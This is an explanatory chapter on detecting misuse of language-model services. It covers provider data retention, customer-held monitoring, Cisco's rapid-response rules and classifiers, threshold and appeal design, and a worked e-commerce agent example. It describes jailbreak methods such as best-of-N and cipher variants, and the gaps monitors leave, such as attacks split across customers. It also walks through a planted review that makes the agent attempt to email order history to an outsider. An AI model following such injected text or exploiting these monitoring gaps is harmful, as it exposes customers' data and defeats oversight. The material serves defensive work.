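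Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives best-of-N jailbreaking as one reason for the retention rule. In this attack, someone resubmits the same request hundreds of times with small changes, hoping that one version gets through. If a classifier blocks at 0.5 and scores each version 0.3, a monitor that discards each request after scoring it has nothing to flag. Keeping an hour of history could let the monitor find 300 near-copies from one account.

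By default, no Anthropic employee can read the retained conversations. If an automated system flags one, a small group of approved reviewers can open it, and a tamper-proof log records each access. Anthropic deletes unflagged conversations after 30 days unless the law requires otherwise. If its classifiers flag a conversation as violating its usage policy, Anthropic may keep the text for up to two years and the classifier scores for up to seven. Keeping the scores longer is a useful compromise because they reveal little about what someone wrote but still show that an account has been flagged before.

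OpenAI also keeps its API monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default. Approved customers can have their prompts and responses left out of these logs, but they are then responsible for making sure their own users follow OpenAI's rules. OpenAI can still keep usage data that contains no customer content. However, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that its existing safeguards for these customers judge each interaction separately. Such safeguards can miss a decomposition attack or an agent that keeps stolen passwords from one session to the next.

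#### Monitoring data that the customer holds

Both companies now offer a way to monitor across requests without holding the text themselves. Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards entered public beta in November 2026. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that prompts and responses go into cloud storage that the customer controls and encrypts with its own keys. Anthropic's automated systems scan them there for patterns. When they find one, they create an alert that contains no prompts or responses, and the customer's security team investigates. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, the patterns include attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and signs of stolen credentials.

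OpenAI's version, Private Safety Processing, gives the customer the full alert and gives OpenAI only its category and severity. A customer who wants to appeal a decision can share the content.

These designs recover much of what the provider loses under zero retention, but not all of it. The provider's staff still can't confirm an alert by reading the conversation. Anthropic doesn't train classifiers on this data, so a false alarm at a bank won't improve the detector unless the bank reports it. An attack split between two customers leaves part of the evidence in each one's storage, and only a system with access to both could connect the parts. Alerting a customer also does little good if its own managers ordered the misuse. OpenAI's category and severity signal helps in that case, because OpenAI can act on it without the customer's cooperation.

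The provider's software still has to decrypt and read customers' text, so their privacy depends on what that software can send out. Customers also have to staff the reviews. Neither company's announcement gives a recall or false-positive rate, so customers can't yet estimate how much work the reviews will take.

### The life of a detection

Developers of malware defences assume that some attacks will get through, and plan to respond quickly. *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection* (Swanda, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes how Cisco applied this approach to attacks on language models.

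The cycle starts with a report. Every night, Cisco's software collects new papers, security blogs and vulnerability notices from the previous day. Threat reports from AI companies are another natural source. The software gives each item a priority from 0 to 5:

$$P = \frac{T + 0.5M + S + 0.5E}{3}$$

Here $T$ is the priority of the attack technique, $M$ is the priority of the affected models, $S$ is the credibility of the source and $E$ reflects how easy the attack is to carry out and how easily Cisco can build a defence. A technique with $T=5$, $M=4$ and $E=4$ scores 3.7 if the source's credibility is 2, and 4.7 if it is 5. Cisco gives preprints a lower credibility score because they have not been peer reviewed and some describe attacks that are only theoretical. The lower score keeps the queue short, but it can delay work on a real attack that appears first in a preprint.

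Items above a threshold go to an analyst. A language model drafts a summary, and the analyst checks it against the original and decides whether a text-matching rule could catch the attack. Cisco writes these rules in YARA, a format that security teams developed to identify malware. YARA rules combine text patterns with conditions such as "and" and "not", and they suit attacks that reuse a template. Attacks that vary more require a classifier, so Cisco's software applies the new attack technique to a list of harmful requests to produce training examples before many real ones exist.

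#### Testing and release

Cisco runs each new set of rules on its stored prompts and compares the results with those of the old set. Someone inspects the differences, because a rule meant for one jailbreak may also match a popular customer-service template. Cisco then deploys the rules to a test environment before releasing them to customers in stages.

A new classifier takes longer, from several days to weeks, because retraining can change its decisions on prompts unrelated to the new attack. Cisco runs it in shadow deployment first. Cisco never edits a released version and runs each new version beside the old one, so a customer who has trouble can switch back at once. Swanda and colleagues attribute this caution to past security updates that broke customers' systems, including CrowdStrike's in 2024.

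These comparisons depend on accurate labels. If 500 of 100,000 stored prompts labelled harmless are really attacks, a detector with 90% recall and a 0.05% false-positive rate would correctly flag 450 attacks and wrongly flag about 50 harmless prompts. Both groups would count as false positives, so the measured false-positive rate would be 0.5%, ten times the true rate, and the team might reject a good detector. Reviewers should therefore read a sample of the supposed false positives before anyone changes a threshold.

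#### What a few examples can do

Swanda and colleagues publish no performance figures for Cisco's system, but an earlier experiment, *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024), gives some idea of what a quick response can achieve. The defender saw one successful example of each of six jailbreak methods. A language model then wrote up to 1,000 imitations per method, applying the method to other harmful requests. The researchers fine-tuned Llama Guard 2 on the imitations and on ordinary prompts, and chose a threshold that kept its original refusal rate.

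Averaged over three protected models, the success rate of attacks using the same methods fell by a factor of more than 240. For variants the defender had not observed, such as the same trick in Morse code instead of a simple letter cipher, it fell by a factor of more than 15. Most of the benefit depended on the imitations. With a guard trained only on repeated copies of the original examples, attacks of both kinds succeeded about 12% of the time, compared with 1.3% when it was trained with all the imitations.

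Text-matching rules written by a language model also cut the success of the same methods more than fifteenfold, but they did much worse than the fine-tuned guard against variants of those methods. This supports Cisco's approach of releasing a rule quickly, then replacing it with a retrained classifier.

The experiment starts after the defender has found a successful jailbreak, and finding one may be the slowest step in practice. The variants were also fixed in advance, so nobody was trying to get around the new defence. Peng and colleagues say that a rapid response works best when each failure does little harm. If people use a new jailbreak successfully 50 times a day and the provider needs three days to find and fix it, 150 attempts succeed before the fix. A provider might accept that for insulting jokes, but not for instructions for making a weapon.

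#### Retiring a rule

Old rules need to be retired eventually because their false alerts add up. If a service has 400 rules and each wrongly flags one conversation in a million, they could produce 4,000 false alerts among 10 million conversations a day. A team can retire a rule once the classifier catches every stored attack that the rule catches, and the rule has found nothing else for, say, 90 days. The stored attacks should stay in the test set so that the team will notice if a later classifier stops catching them.

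### Matching the response to the evidence

A detector's threshold depends on what happens when a score passes it. Suppose that acting on a case prevents harm worth $B$ if the user is misusing the model, and costs an honest user $C$ if not. If the probability of misuse is $p$, acting does more good than harm when

$$pB > (1-p)C, \qquad\text{or}\qquad p > \frac{C}{B+C}$$

With $B=100$, a warning that does 1 unit of harm to an honest user is worthwhile once the probability of misuse reaches about 1%, while a ban that does 900 units of harm requires a probability of 90%. Nobody can measure these harms exactly, but the calculation shows why warnings and bans need different thresholds.

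The table gives reasonable starting points for a service with 10 million conversations a day. Published figures support some of them. Anthropic's probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier, and its full system would have refused 0.05% of queries. The other starting points are judgements that a provider would need to adjust.

| Response | Cost of a mistake to the user | Tolerable share of harmless conversations | Mistakes a day |
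|---|---|---|---|
| Log it and run a second detector | Nothing noticeable | 5% | 500,000 |
| Warn the user | Annoyance, perhaps offence | 0.5% | 50,000 |
| Switch to a weaker model | A worse answer | 1% | 100,000 |
| Block the response | No answer | 0.05% | 5,000 |
| Send it to a human reviewer | Some loss of privacy | 0.005% | 500 |
| Ban the account | Loss of access and perhaps of work | 1 in 10 million | 1 |
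| Report it to the authorities | A possible investigation | None without human confirmation | – |

Human review can tolerate fewer false alerts than blocking because staff must check each one. At five minutes each, 500 false alerts a day take about 42 hours of staff time. Warnings must be wrong less often than switches to a weaker model because a warning amounts to an accusation. A warning also reveals to an attacker that the system is monitored.

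A production system can switch a conversation to a weaker model or to one better suited to it. In October 2025, OpenAI described sending conversations that showed signs of acute distress to a model it considered better at handling them.

For bans and reports, the share of decisions that are wrong is a better measure than the share of conversations affected. If a provider bans 300 accounts a day and 2% of those bans are mistakes, six honest customers lose access each day. Providers should base these decisions on an account's history and a person's judgement. The law requires some reports. For example, OpenAI has to report apparent child sexual abuse material, so it keeps flagged images for manual review even for customers with zero data retention.

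### Appeals and verified access

Appeals correct individual mistakes and help a provider estimate its error rate. If 100 of 1,000 banned users appeal and 30 win, at least 3% of the bans were wrong. Some of the 900 who didn't appeal may also have been banned wrongly, so the provider should review a random sample of their cases too. A reviewer who didn't make the original decision should handle the appeal, and the provider has to keep the evidence until the appeal deadline has passed.

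*Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) describes how online platforms use language models to summarise evidence for reviewers and to draft explanations that cite the relevant rule. The same methods could help a model provider, with some care over how much the explanations reveal. A banned user needs to know which rule the provider thinks they broke and roughly when, but an exact score or the text of a matching detection rule would mostly help attackers.

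Some users would be flagged repeatedly and win each appeal, because their jobs involve the activity the detector looks for. Penetration testers, who break into systems with the owner's permission, need working exploits, and vaccine researchers ask about dangerous viruses. Loosening the threshold for everyone would also let attackers through, so providers verify certain users and give them wider access.

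Anthropic offers the same underlying model in two forms. Fable 5 is generally available and has extra safeguards for hacking and biology, while Mythos 5 is available only to approved partners. With this arrangement, far fewer legitimate requests from approved organisations are blocked by mistake, but an independent researcher without a well-known employer may find it hard to qualify.

Verified access should cover only a stated purpose and expire after a set time. A security company might get permission to test its clients' systems for six months, while its requests about biology still go through the ordinary checks. The provider should keep monitoring the account for theft, because a thief would gain more from a verified account than from an ordinary one.

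### A customer-service agent in full

Many companies that need detection don't run a model themselves. Suppose an online electronics shop builds a customer-service agent on a model it rents through an API. The agent has 40,000 conversations a day, each with five customer messages and three tool calls. It can look up orders, read product reviews and customers' emails, change delivery addresses and issue refunds of up to $200. About 8,000 of its tool calls each day move money or goods. These volumes are assumptions.

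Customers may talk the shop's agent into giving refunds they aren't owed or revealing other people's orders. Attackers may plant instructions in reviews and emails. Strangers may use the agent as a free general-purpose model, and a thief may steal the shop's API key.

#### What each company can see

| Evidence | The shop | The model provider |
|---|---|---|
| Customers' identities, orders and payment history | Yes | Only what the shop includes in a request |
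| Messages, tool calls and tool results | Yes | Yes, but storage depends on the retention agreement |
| Whether a refund was paid or the goods came back | Yes | No, unless a tool result includes it |
| The model's activations | No | Yes |
| Similar attacks on other businesses | No | Yes |
| Use of the shop's API key from elsewhere | Only through usage and billing records | Yes |

The provider sees all 40,000 conversations as coming from a single account. If one customer repeatedly asks about weapons, the provider may have to choose between ignoring the questions and suspending the whole shop. If the API allows it, the shop should attach a pseudonymous customer number to each request so that the provider can report which customer caused an alert.

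The shop also needs to know who runs the provider's side of the monitoring. Anthropic's *API and data retention* names Anthropic as the data processor for customers who rent Claude directly from it. If the shop rents Claude through Amazon Bedrock, Amazon is the processor and, according to Pogorelec, also operates the enterprise safeguards.

#### The detectors

The cheapest protection is a set of fixed rules that the shop's own software enforces whatever the model writes. The agent can open only the logged-in customer's orders, can't refund more than the customer paid, and can email only the address on file. These rules might stop 60 tool calls a day, mostly the model's own mistakes.

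A text classifier checks the 30,000 tool results a day that contain outsiders' writing, such as reviews and emails. When it flags a passage, the software withholds that passage and the agent continues without it. Prompt Guard 2 flagged 0.6% of harmless results in the AgentDojo test, and the same rate here would mean 180 false alerts a day.

An action checker then examines the 8,000 calls that would move money or goods. The checker is a language model that reads the customer's messages, the shop's refund policy and the proposed action, but not the reviews or emails. Anthropic's two-stage checker for Claude Code blocked 0.4% of harmless actions and missed 17% of unauthorised ones. If the shop's checker had the same error rates and ten actions a day were unauthorised, it would hold about eight of those and 32 legitimate ones. About one in five held actions would be unauthorised, which is a good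 ratio for a reviewer.

A guard model with a short written policy checks all 200,000 daily customer messages for harmful requests and for use unrelated to the shop. At a threshold that flags 0.1% of messages, the agent declines about 200 a day, and no one needs to review them individually.

A stateful monitor runs overnight and ranks customers by their last 30 days of refunds, declined messages and blocked calls, and by any payment card they share with other accounts. Staff review the top 25. Reviewing a fixed number of customers suits this monitor better than using a score cutoff, because the shop can plan its staffing.

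Finally, the shop restricts its API key to its own servers, one model and a daily budget. A breach of any limit triggers an alert, and the shop replaces the key.

| Detector | Checks a day | Alerts a day | Response | Staff time a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 120,000 tool calls | 60 | Refuse the call | None |
| Injection classifier | 30,000 tool results | 180 | Withhold the passage | None |
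| Action checker | 8,000 actions | 40 | Hold for staff | 2.7 hours |
| Guard model | 200,000 messages | 200 | Decline | None |
| Customer-history monitor | All recent customers | 25 | Review | 3.3 hours |
| API key limits | All requests | Rare | Replace the key | Very little |
| Random sample | 40 conversations | – | Review | 1.3 hours |

If reviewers spend four minutes on each held action, eight on each customer's history and two on each random conversation, the work takes about 7.3 hours a day. That is 51 hours over a seven-day week, more than one full-time job. Reviewing all 505 alerts at four minutes each would take nearly 34 hours a day.

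#### Setting the thresholds

The shop should first run the detectors in shadow mode for two weeks, during which the injection classifier would score about 420,000 tool results. To flag 0.6% of them, the shop sets the threshold at the 2,520th highest score. Staff then read a few hundred of the flagged results. If many are real attacks, the false-positive rate is lower than 0.6%, and the shop may be able to lower the threshold and catch more attacks.

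The random sample can reveal only common failures. If staff review 1,200 conversations in a month and find no missed misuse, the true rate could still be 0.25%, or 100 conversations a day. The shop can get better evidence from its warehouse, because a refunded return that never arrives is a possible fraud found without relying on any detector. If accountants confirm 50 such frauds in a month and the monitors had flagged 38 of them, recall for that kind of fraud was about 76%.

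#### An attack from start to finish

Suppose an attacker posts a laptop review containing an instruction to email the customer's order history to an outside address. The injection classifier misses it. When a customer asks whether the laptop is good, the agent reads the review and tries to send the email, but the fixed rule blocks it because the address isn't the one on file.

The software alerts a member of staff after the third refusal in an hour, since a single refusal could be a mistake by the model. She finds that the model retrieved the same review in all three conversations, so she removes it and searches the log for its document number. The search returns 212 conversations from the past week, and their tool-call records show that no email was sent. She then adds the review to the classifier's test set, writes a temporary rule to match its wording, and reports the attack to the model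 provider, which can check whether other shops have the same problem.

The investigation depends on the shop having stored document numbers and tool calls with each conversation. The shop could keep full text for 30 days, flagged cases until any dispute is over, and scores and tool-call records for a year, with card numbers masked in all of them. It also has to decide in advance what happens if a detector stops working. If the action checker fails, the agent can still answer questions about laptops, but refunds and address changes should wait for a person.
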